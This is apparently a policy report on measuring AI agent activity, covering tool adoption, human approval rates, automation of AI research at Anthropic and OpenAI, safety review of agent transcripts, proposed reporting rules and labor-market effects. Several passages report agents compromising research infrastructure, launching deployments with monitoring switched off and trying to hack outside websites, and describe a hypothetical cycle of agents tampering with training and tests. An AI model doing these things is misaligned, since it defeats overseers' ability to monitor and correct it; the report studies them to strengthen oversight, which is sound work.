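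Most of these figures come from one company and describe its own products or staff. A measure from outside the AI companies covers the tools that developers make available to agents. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that the share of tools that let agents act directly, for instance by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They argue that ways to monitor agents are developing too slowly.

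In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the growth.

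Download counts show how often people install a tool, not how often agents call it. A business that installs a payment tool once and makes a million payments adds one download, while a developer who reinstalls it on a fresh computer every morning adds one a day. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages to download data, and warns that the download numbers may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

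The share of action tools also doesn't measure supervision. The refund shop would install the same payment tool whether an employee approved every refund or none, so the share doesn't reflect any of the three stages. It helps show how much damage a lapse in oversight could do, so it is useful to read it alongside the approval figures. A fall in approvals is more worrying if agents can now send money than if they can only look things up.

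Public tools can appear well before mainstream products offer the same function. According to Stein, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar was available in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein counted 1,578 tool packages that could make payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025. He suggests that financial authorities could use such trends to decide which companies to interview or ask for usage data.

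The dashboard described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* covers the same sixteen months as the study. The institute's chart caption gives the starting share as 24% instead of 27%, a difference too small to affect the trend. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, so a longer series may reveal less. Installing a browser tool shows little about what the agent will do with it. The method would stop working if agents built their own tools as they needed them.

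### Thresholds without a required form of involvement

Anthropic concluded in February that it was too early to mandate particular forms of human involvement. It recommended that policymakers focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding compulsory approvals, but its later test supports the argument. In that test, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, and all of them would have complied with a rule requiring a person to approve every action.

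A threshold can in effect require a particular form of human involvement even if the law does not mention one. If a regulator penalised companies whenever more than half of sessions ran on auto-approval, the companies would bring back permission prompts. A change in product settings could also push the figure past the threshold. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts with automated checks as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A count that treated these sessions as auto-approved would have jumped that month without anyone choosing to supervise less. The earlier rise from 20% to 40% reflected users' own choices, so the two periods are not comparable.

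Approval and interruption figures are better suited to deciding where to inspect. In the regulator's example, an inspection costs 10 and saves a net 70 if it finds eroded oversight, so it is worthwhile when the probability of erosion is above 10/70, or about 14%. A regulator who starts at 20% would inspect every company without the figures, and can use them to identify companies to skip. If the better alarm does not go off, the probability falls to 6% and the regulator can skip the inspection. The weaker alarm lowers it only to 14% when it does not go off, which is roughly the threshold, so skipping the inspection saves nothing.

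A threshold for penalties could apply to the errors that get past every check. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, and its agents attempt a dangerous command in 100 of them. If people catch 13.6% of these attempts, as the testers did, about 86 get through. To meet a limit of 50, the company could choose to raise the catch rate to 50%, improve the agent until it made no more than 57 attempts, or add automated checks. Planting errors would give an estimate of the catch rate, and independent review of a sample of sessions would give an estimate of the number of attempts.

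The limit could also vary with the stakes. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk deployments most heavily, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Stein calls for models of each sector to identify the point at which agent activity becomes a risk to the whole system, but leaves the number to future work. One example is the point at which agents make a large enough share of financial transfers to create such a risk.

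Anthropic has since moved towards measuring the ability to intervene, one of the subjects of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's February advice did not give a date after which mandates would stop being premature. A regulator could set a date by requiring planted-error tests on people's ordinary work for a year, then using the results to choose a limit.

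## Using figures from inside AI companies in safety policy

The companies that build the most capable models would be a natural place to start such tests, because their agents now do much of the work of building the next models. This work, which companies call AI research and development (AI R&D), includes writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results. Reporting is also more developed for these agents than for any others. Two companies have published figures on them, the research organisation Epoch AI has devised a scale for how independently they work, and several groups have drafted reporting rules.

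Counting agent activity is easier inside AI companies than elsewhere because the developer owns the model, runs the agents and employs the people who supervise them. It is therefore clear who should count the activity, unlike in HubSpot's case, where it could be either the company or its customers. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

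The main danger, which Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle", is also specific to these agents. A company uses agents to help train and test a new model. If the agents pursue goals that the company did not intend, they could tamper with the training so that the new model shares those goals, and with the tests that would reveal the problem. The company then uses the new, more capable model to help develop the next one. The full cycle is hypothetical, but it would depend on people failing to notice what agents were doing, so figures on oversight are directly relevant.

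Capability tests cannot replace such figures, and some can no longer measure much improvement. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

### From a figure to a safety measure

Officials could set a rule in advance under which a figure triggers a safety measure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes such a rule for automated AI R&D. Officials would identify the activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as running existing models, building applications, or making automated research safer.

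Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would allow stronger action. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security secretary. Pistillo and colleagues argue that officials would need to know how far a company has automated its research to use such powers well.

According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking capabilities.

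In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction increased security around one model but did little to slow research overall. A government that wanted to slow research would need figures for total computing power as well as for the restricted model.

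An incident and a capability finding prompted these measures, and agent activity statistics played no part. Before June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. If a warning threshold had been set at equal hours, OpenAI would probably have crossed it in June, a few weeks before it discovered the compromise, but one incident cannot show that the two were related. By August the agents' hours were three times the staff's, so the threshold could not have given a second warning. A fixed threshold on a steadily rising figure is better suited to triggering a one-off requirement, such as an audit, than to repeated alarms.

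### What Anthropic measured in September 2026

Anthropic published three measurements on September 17: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company also described its methods so that other developers could use them. The release came days after Amodei called on developers to coordinate a slowdown.

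For the first measurement, Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0 to AL5, and had its own models do the grading. The table combines the definitions and results from Pistillo and colleagues. The AL3 share comes from subtracting the AL4 share from the total for AL3 and above.

| Automation level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, full autonomy | AI does the work without people | None of the work measured |
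| AL4, "AI leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct its course and approve the result | 26% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; people make the decisions and join the parts together | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

Suppose an engineer wants training code to run faster. At AL3 she divides up the job, asks an agent to write each part, chooses between the approaches it offers and assembles the result. At AL4 she asks for code that runs 10% faster, and the agent finds the slow parts, rewrites them and tests the new version before she approves it. She approves the result in both cases, so the 26% does not measure unsupervised activity. Her approval may still be a weak check, since testers rarely refused dangerous commands.

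The AI-led share rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. This could be because people handed existing tasks to agents, or because agents took on new ones. For example, a company might have 100 research tasks, one of them AI-led. Because agents are cheap, it might add 34 AI-led experiments that it would never have paid people to run. AI would then lead 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people would still lead the same 99. A regulator could separate the two explanations by asking for the number of tasks at each level as well as the shares.

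Two measurements are also too few to project the trend. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach about 51% in February 2027. If it started at 1% and follows the S-shaped curve common in the adoption of new technology, it will reach about 92% by then.

For the second measurement, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August, when about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time. Monitoring software blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news report. That comes to at least 21,000 in the month. 杨 cautions that the blocking rate is not a rate of errors or dangerous behaviour. It would fall if the agents behaved better or if the software blocked less readily.

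The third measurement covers computing power. Anthropic considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D and therefore a possible means of slowing development. In the week of July 13 to 20, the company used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power for safety work. The share was about 12% within AI-led R&D.

The choice between those two percentages could decide whether a company complied with a rule. Suppose a regulator required any company where AI leads at least 25% of R&D to spend 10% of its R&D computing power on safety. Anthropic would have crossed the 25% threshold in August and, if its safety share was still at July's 6%, would have had to raise it by four percentage points. If the rule counted only the computing power used for AI-led R&D, the company would already have complied.

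Grading matters just as much near a threshold. If the 26% represented 260 of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, moving 11 of them from AL4 to AL3 would lower the share to 24.9%, and the rule would not apply. A company whose own model did the grading would have a reason to look for 11 tasks to downgrade. An outside evaluator could regrade a sample. Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

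### OpenAI's agent workdays

OpenAI calculated that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had risen to 5.7 by November, citing the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

A ratio of 5.7 to 1 means that agents account for about 85% of the combined working time of people and agents. Comparing this with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show that OpenAI has automated far more of its research, because the two figures can move in opposite directions. For example, one hypothetical researcher works an eight-hour day and closely directs six agents, which run throughout. Another gives an agent a high-level request in the morning, and it finishes the day's only research task in two hours.

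| | Six agents under close direction | One agent with a high-level request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | 6 | 0.25 |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | 0% | 100% |

The ratio also depends on how fast the model works. If a new model did the same work in half the time, OpenAI's ratio would drop from 5.7 to about 2.9, even though people would be doing no more of the work than before.

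Wilmers and colleagues give the closest match at Anthropic, a ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour in August. That is about twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month, but the difference may arise from what each figure covers. Anthropic's includes employees throughout the company but only interactive agents. OpenAI's covers its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and most of their use of coding agents.

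OpenAI's ratio is more useful for tracking OpenAI over time, if the method stays the same. Other figures in the September instalment are more informative about control. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what researchers' agents wrote, which suggests that people were still choosing the direction of research. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports success rates by type of task, using the same list of tasks as Anthropic, but does not report automation levels. If it did, the companies' figures would be much easier to compare.

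### How much agent activity safety reviewers read

Pistillo and colleagues combine three numbers from Anthropic to estimate how many of its agents' transcripts, or records of their work, people review for safety:

1. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. It flags one or two in every thousand. At two per thousand, the weekly total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002, or 50 million transcripts. At one per thousand, it is 100 million.
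3. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week.
4. Dividing 50 by 50 million gives 0.0001%, and dividing it by 100 million gives 0.00005%.

People review an estimated one in every one or two million transcripts, and one in every 2,000 that the software flags. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic's count of agents allows a rough check of the transcript estimate. If 30,000 agents run day and night, they work about five million hours a week, so 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would average three to six minutes of work each. That is plausible if one project produces many transcripts. The share of projects in which a safety reviewer reads something could then be much higher than the share of transcripts that reviewers read.

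The estimate also leaves out most of the human attention that agents receive, because it covers only dedicated safety review and not engineers' routine checks of their own agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues sometimes shorten the finding to say that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know about this limit. They infer that software escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but people may not have read every escalated session.

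If people read only a tiny share of transcripts, that could reflect weak oversight or good filtering. Suppose 40 of every 50 million transcripts record serious sabotage, and a company produces 50 million a week. People who read 50 random transcripts each week would expect to find a case of serious sabotage about once every 480 years, so they need software to choose which transcripts they read. The table compares two hypothetical filters and assumes that people recognise sabotage whenever they read it.

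| | Good filtering | Weak filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that record sabotage | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by software | 36 | 20 |
| Of these, among the 50 that people read | 34 | 5 |
| Share of sabotage that people find | 85% | 12.5% |
| Share of all transcripts that people read | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

The share of transcripts that people read is the same in both columns, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. If the agents produced twice as many transcripts and people still read 50, the share would halve even if the filter worked as well as before.

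Reading a random sample of the flags that the software discards would help. If people read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of discarded flags were serious, but 1% of 100,000 flags a week is still 1,000. Lowering that limit to 50 serious flags a week would require reading about 6,000 discarded flags, which would take more than two years if people read 50 a week. Sampling is even less practical for the tens of millions of transcripts that the software never flags, so Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws and counting how many escape detection.

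Most of the evidence so far concerns the automated monitors. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested them at both companies by planting failures in records of agents' work. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic wrote in August that it had not extensively evaluated the human review step or the AI summaries used before it.

The first stage of filtering may also be unreliable. Monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch, and OpenAI has disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring switched off. The review share is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's safety review depends almost entirely on software, but it does not show whether the software is good enough. A regulator who required people to read 0.01% of transcripts would raise the number read each week from 50 to at least 5,000, but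 might learn little if the extra transcripts were badly chosen.

### Who would report what to whom

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 measures and divides the work of collecting them. Companies would start with those that are easier to collect, such as surveys of staff, the number of researchers and lists of what agents may do without approval. Governments would set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the uses of computing power, and computing's share of R&D spending. Outside researchers would estimate what they could from public sources and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

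Many of these measures track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can affect both. Suppose a company's AI-produced work needs 1,000 hours of checking a week and gets 700, leaving a gap of 300. Agents then double their output, and new AI tools let each reviewer check twice as much. The work now needs 2,000 hours of checking and gets the equivalent of 1,400, so the gap has doubled to 600, though a regulator who looked only at the amount of review would see an improvement.

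The hours of checking needed are hard to measure, and people disagree about how much checking is enough. A more direct measure that Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking oversight is the proportion of AI-produced work later found to have defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. If defects rise among lightly checked work and stay steady elsewhere, the company has a reason to check more. This measure takes the most effort of those they recommend, because a company must label each piece of work and trace what happens to it.

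One proposal is for governments to combine companies' confidential reports into figures for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets but make the figures harder to act on. If AI led 5% of research at two companies, 10% at two others and 70% at a fifth, the average would be 20%, and a 25% threshold applied to that average would miss the fifth company. A government could publish the average but apply the threshold to each company's own report.

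In November, Pistillo and colleagues called for a more formal system. They asked the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, to set up a task force and quickly write a reporting standard. Companies would report to government in confidence, publish the information in the safety and transparency reports that state laws require, or do both. Government assessors or independent evaluators would check the reports. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, partly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

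Their standard would cover how far agents direct research, as well as measures of review such as the time between flagging a problem and fixing it. Companies would report automation levels for each type of task and mark any line of research in which AI leads every task, since company-wide figures can hide such cases. They would also report the resources that agents can use without approval, especially computing power. An agent that can start its own training experiments might have a great deal of influence over the next model, while one that makes code run faster has little, however independently it works.

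Pistillo and colleagues count the resources of groups of agents as well as individual agents, because a limit on each agent may not limit the total. If a company let each agent spend $10,000 on an experiment without approval, 500 agents working together could spend $5 million.

Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, releasing a model internally or shutting agents down. They would then report every case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is not a substitute, because it leaves out safety-critical decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

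Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that the state require reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. They propose more detailed reporting, because Anthropic published only company-wide shares. Developers may accept some requirements. OpenAI, for example, wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

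These reporting requirements would restrain a company only if officials attached consequences to the figures, as IFP proposes. The triggers in the last column below are illustrations and are not part of the proposals.

| What companies would report | Who would receive it | A possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation level for each type of task | Government, the public or both (Pistillo and colleagues) | An outside audit when AI leads every task in a line of research |
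| Computing power that agents can use without approval | Government, the public or both (Pistillo and colleagues) | Human approval for any further spending above a set total |
| Reserved decisions that an agent made | Government, the public or both (Pistillo and colleagues) | An inspection after a single case |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Government, in confidence (Chan and colleagues) | Tighter limits on the agents involved |
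| How computing power is divided | Government, in confidence (Chan and colleagues) | A shift towards safety research when automation passes a threshold |

A breach of a reserved decision is the easiest trigger to set, because one case is enough and nobody has to know the normal rate. But a company that reserved two decisions would have fewer breaches to report than one that reserved twenty, so officials would need to set a minimum list. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that CAISSI could develop a common set of categories.

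### Agents outside the AI companies

Figures from a few AI companies are weak evidence about agents in the rest of the economy. AI researchers are unusually skilled at using agents, can spend heavily on them (the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day in August) and mostly work with code they can test. The refund shop has none of these advantages. Even if AI led half of Anthropic's research next year, the shop's manager would still not know how many bad refunds her agent paid, and a consumer protection agency would have no more reason to inspect the shop.

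The best argument for using these figures is that some risks may appear inside AI companies first. Apollo Research argued in 2025 that developers would use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and that these internal systems would pose the highest risk of people losing control. Pistillo and colleagues say that the first real-world incidents of this kind came in 2026, that all of them began with internal use, and that they involved all the leading AI companies. In some cases agents tried to hack government websites or other companies, which put people at risk who had never chosen to use the agents.

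This is a strong reason to collect figures from inside AI companies to help prevent a developer from losing control of its own agents. It is a much weaker reason to collect them for dealing with fraud, careless automation or misuse by customers, which depend on how other organisations set up agents after release. A safety agency could reasonably begin with a handful of developers, but it would need separate figures from banks or hospitals before setting rules for them.

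If developers use a model for months before selling it, figures on problems in their own use could still give other organisations time to prepare. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could similarly be a leading indicator for employment, because it has adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than most employers.

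## Using agent activity figures in labor policy

If Anthropic is a leading indicator for employment, hiring is likely to change first at other employers. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents took on more work, Anthropic recruited for a smaller share of junior technical positions, while its staff produced more code and closed more sales per person. If other employers follow, young applicants will struggle to find jobs before experienced staff lose theirs.

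Officials have at least three decisions to make about such a change, and each calls for different facts.

| Decision | What officials need to know | What agent activity figures can add |
|---|---|---|
| Where to spend retraining money | Which tasks are going to agents, who used to do them, where those people live | An early indication of the tasks |
| When to extend unemployment benefits | How many people are losing jobs, and how fast | Very little |
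| What employers must tell workers before a layoff | Whether one employer's cuts follow from its own use of AI | Records of the work that employer's agents took over |

Unemployment insurance depends least on these figures. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. With a trigger like that, the government can pay people who lost their jobs without deciding whether AI was the cause. But the help comes only after the jobs are gone. It also does little for people who were never hired, because US unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past earnings.

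Agent activity figures are better suited to planning retraining. Courses take months, so an early indication of which tasks agents are taking over could be useful. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste money, while underpreparing could leave workers without help to move into new jobs.

### From a usage record to an occupation

A labor agency cannot use a total of tool calls until someone connects the calls to jobs. The most developed attempt is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude. The method has four steps:

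1. An AI classifier reads an anonymised record and picks the closest match from a standard list of occupational tasks, such as the US Labor Department's O*NET database.
2. The list assigns each task to an occupation. Handling a refund, for example, would belong to customer service representatives.
3. The classifier marks the use as automation, if the person delegates the task with little or no further input, or as augmentation, if the person works through it with the AI.
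4. Analysts add up the results for each task or occupation.

A person may still have supervised work that is labeled automation. Anthropic counts two patterns as automation: plain instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then a more casual version. An exchange can therefore count as automation even if the person sends a draft back four times.

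The second step can also point to the wrong workers, because it identifies the occupation that usually does a task, not the person who made the request. When Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their activity in mid-2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. If a manager uses Claude to write a small program, the session is counted under programming, just as it would be if a programmer had used Claude to finish her own work sooner. The manager may no longer need the programmer, whereas the programmer may only have become more productive. An agency planning courses would want to tell these cases apart, but the occupational total combines them.

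### What the Economic Index has found

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on Claude.ai, its chat service. Part of that gap probably exists because API requests come from a company's own software, often with no person present to discuss the answer.

The 77% is also a share of Claude's use, not of an occupation's total work, which is much larger. If customer service in some region took 100,000 hours a week and Claude handled the equivalent of 1,000 of them, 77% automation would mean 770 automated hours, or less than 1% of the total.

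In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of task complexity, skill, purpose, success and the autonomy people give Claude. Anthropic calls them a leading indicator of AI's "potential" economic impacts, which is a weaker claim than predicting job losses. To show that the measures lead employment, researchers would have to find that changes in them repeatedly came before changes in employment in the same occupations.

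The latest edition, from June 2026, uses the automation share to compare groups of users but gives no new overall figure to compare with the 77%, so the Index cannot show whether business use has become more automated since 2025. It does show that AI autonomy differs between products. On a five-point scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. Someone producing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically goes back and forth 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

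The gap remains, at 0.26 points, when both groups use Anthropic's Sonnet model. Measured delegation could therefore rise because people switch products, even if the AI does not improve. A labor agency would still be seeing real delegation, but the rise might come all at once after a product launch and then level off.

Anthropic also found a reason to expect less displacement in well-paid work. In conversations about tasks from higher-wage occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for tasks from the lowest-paid third of occupations, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Users contributed more as Claude produced more, which Anthropic considers closer to augmentation than to displacement. But the comparison covers only chat and Cowork, not Claude Code, where people delegate most.

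The survey results offer similarly limited reassurance. People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. They worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. People who delegate tasks may have quite different prospects from those who used to be given them, and the survey mostly reached people who delegate. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of US employment.

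### Why activity is not displacement

Suppose a web developer's agent makes 100 tool calls in a day, mostly to rerun the same tests after each change, and saves her one hour. A bookkeeper's agent makes 5 calls to match payments to invoices and saves him two hours. The developer's agent made 95% of the two agents' calls but saved 33% of the total hours.

If an agency divided 1,000 retraining places between the two occupations by tool calls, developers would get 952 and bookkeepers 48. If it divided them by hours saved, developers would get 333 and bookkeepers 667. Because software work produces so many of the tool calls that AI companies record, an agency using real totals would risk the same mistake.

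Hours saved are a better guide, but they do not determine what happens to jobs. Say a company has four bookkeepers who each work eight hours a day. With agents, the work that used to take them 32 hours takes 24, so three people could do it.

| What the company does | Bookkeepers left | Tool calls a day | Hours saved a day | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lays one off | 3 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Does not replace one who leaves | 3 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
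| Keeps all four and takes on a third more work | 4 | 27 | 10.7 | 0 |

Agents are most active, and save the most time, in the one case where no job is lost. A count of layoffs would include only the first case, because the second eliminates a job without a layoff.

Agent activity can differ widely from employment. OpenAI found that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users of Codex, its coding agent, among its own employees were each regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. At eight hours to a job, that equals seven and a half jobs per employee, an implausible estimate of how many people the company would otherwise have hired. Counting the text that a model processes and writes is no more reliable. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but in Anthropic's June data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one twentieth as much text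 as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

### OpenAI's figures for Europe

OpenAI's October 2026 figures cover a whole region and come closer to showing where agents are spreading. According to webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026), agents accounted for more than 50% of the output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) that EU firms generated on OpenAI's business accounts by the end of September. The number of staff at small and medium-sized businesses using agents each week grew more than eightfold between early May and October 5.

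Neither figure means that agents do half of anyone's work. OpenAI found that, as of June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, and explained that agents generate more text because they carry out longer tasks. If an agent's task produced 40 times as much text as a chatbot's answer, agents would write half of all tokens while handling only one request in 41. The eightfold growth partly reflects the July launch of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and because the starting number is unpublished, readers can't work out from the growth how many people now use agents.

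The national figures look more useful for deciding where to spend money. Agents' share of output tokens in September ranged from 85% in Lithuania to 22% in Slovenia. A labor ministry might take Lithuania's figure as a warning of displacement, while OpenAI, which sells the agents, treats slow adoption as the problem and wants businesses to move beyond experiments. The data support neither conclusion without employment figures from the same countries. A few companies that run agents heavily could also account for much of a small country's total.

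The same level of AI use could affect jobs differently across countries. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* points out that licensing systems and local institutions help determine whether AI changes jobs. A ministry could still use the national shares to choose where to survey employers first, as long as it did not use them to allocate training money.

### Payroll records, surveys and layoff counts

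The strongest reason to take usage data seriously is that researchers have found a matching pattern in payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After controlling for shocks to particular firms, the paper found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates work, a distinction the paper drew from early Economic Index data. The result also held when the analysis excluded technology firms, so a slump in that industry is unlikely to explain it.

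*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two analysts at the investment firm Apollo, used Economic Index data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the labor market adjusted mainly through employment, with little change in pay.

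Age could explain part of the disagreement about jobs. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16% fall among them lowers its total employment by 1.6%, which a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss. This does not resolve the disagreement about pay, which matters for policy. Young people who cannot find a first job may need training or subsidised work, while employed people whose pay lags may gain more from wage support.

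Interview evidence on hiring is consistent with the payroll records. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about how AI is changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. One AI company's customers do not represent employers in general, and interviews cannot establish how many positions went unfilled. Still, Anthropic's own recruitment, the ADP records and these interviews all suggest that AI's effect on employment appears first in hiring.

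The usual public measures are poorly suited to detecting when AI agents do work that people would otherwise do. The Census Bureau's business survey, like other adoption surveys, records whether a firm uses AI but not how much work the AI does. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work, which misses agents that run without an employee and people who no longer have a job. Goldman Sachs and the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas count layoffs attributed to AI, which leaves out people companies decided not to hire.

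| Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company usage records | Tasks people give to that company's AI | Other companies' AI; what happens to the workers |
| Census Bureau survey | Firms that use AI | How much work the AI does |
| Gallup survey | Employees who use AI, and how often | Agents running in the background; people out of work |
| Layoff counts | Cuts that employers blame on AI | Reduced hiring; cuts with a different stated reason |
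| Payroll records | Employment and pay by age and occupation | Why they changed |

Layoff counts get the most attention. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January through November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts Challenger counted. The figure for the same period in 2025 was 54,694. After three quiet months, insurers and consumer products companies joined technology companies in citing AI.

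Some of the rise could come from how employers explain job cuts. A company can present cuts as a plan to use AI when weak sales are part of the reason, because the plan sounds better to investors. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not support the number of cuts that employers were blaming on AI. Usage records could help check these explanations, since an employer that says agents replaced 500 claims handlers should have records of agents handling claims.

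Agent activity figures alone are not enough to guide labor policy. The advocacy group TechEquity reviewed 28 widely cited publications on AI and employment. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* criticises work that relies only on AI companies' data, and calls for evidence from workers and the companies adopting AI as well.

### Making employers report

Legislators have tried to fill the gap by asking employers directly. The most prominent attempt is the U.S. *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on November 5, 2025. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December.

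The Senate bill would apply to federal agencies, publicly traded companies and certain private ones, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*. They would report to the Department of Labor every quarter. MeriTalk says the reports would cover layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI. Including unfilled positions is an advantage over existing layoff counts because it could capture the second bookkeeping case in the table above.

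Warner argues that the bill is needed because policy requires a clear picture of which jobs are disappearing, who is being retrained and where new work is appearing (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version, adds that nobody yet knows when or how far AI will change the workforce. Reports from employers would at least contain information about jobs, which counts of tool calls do not.

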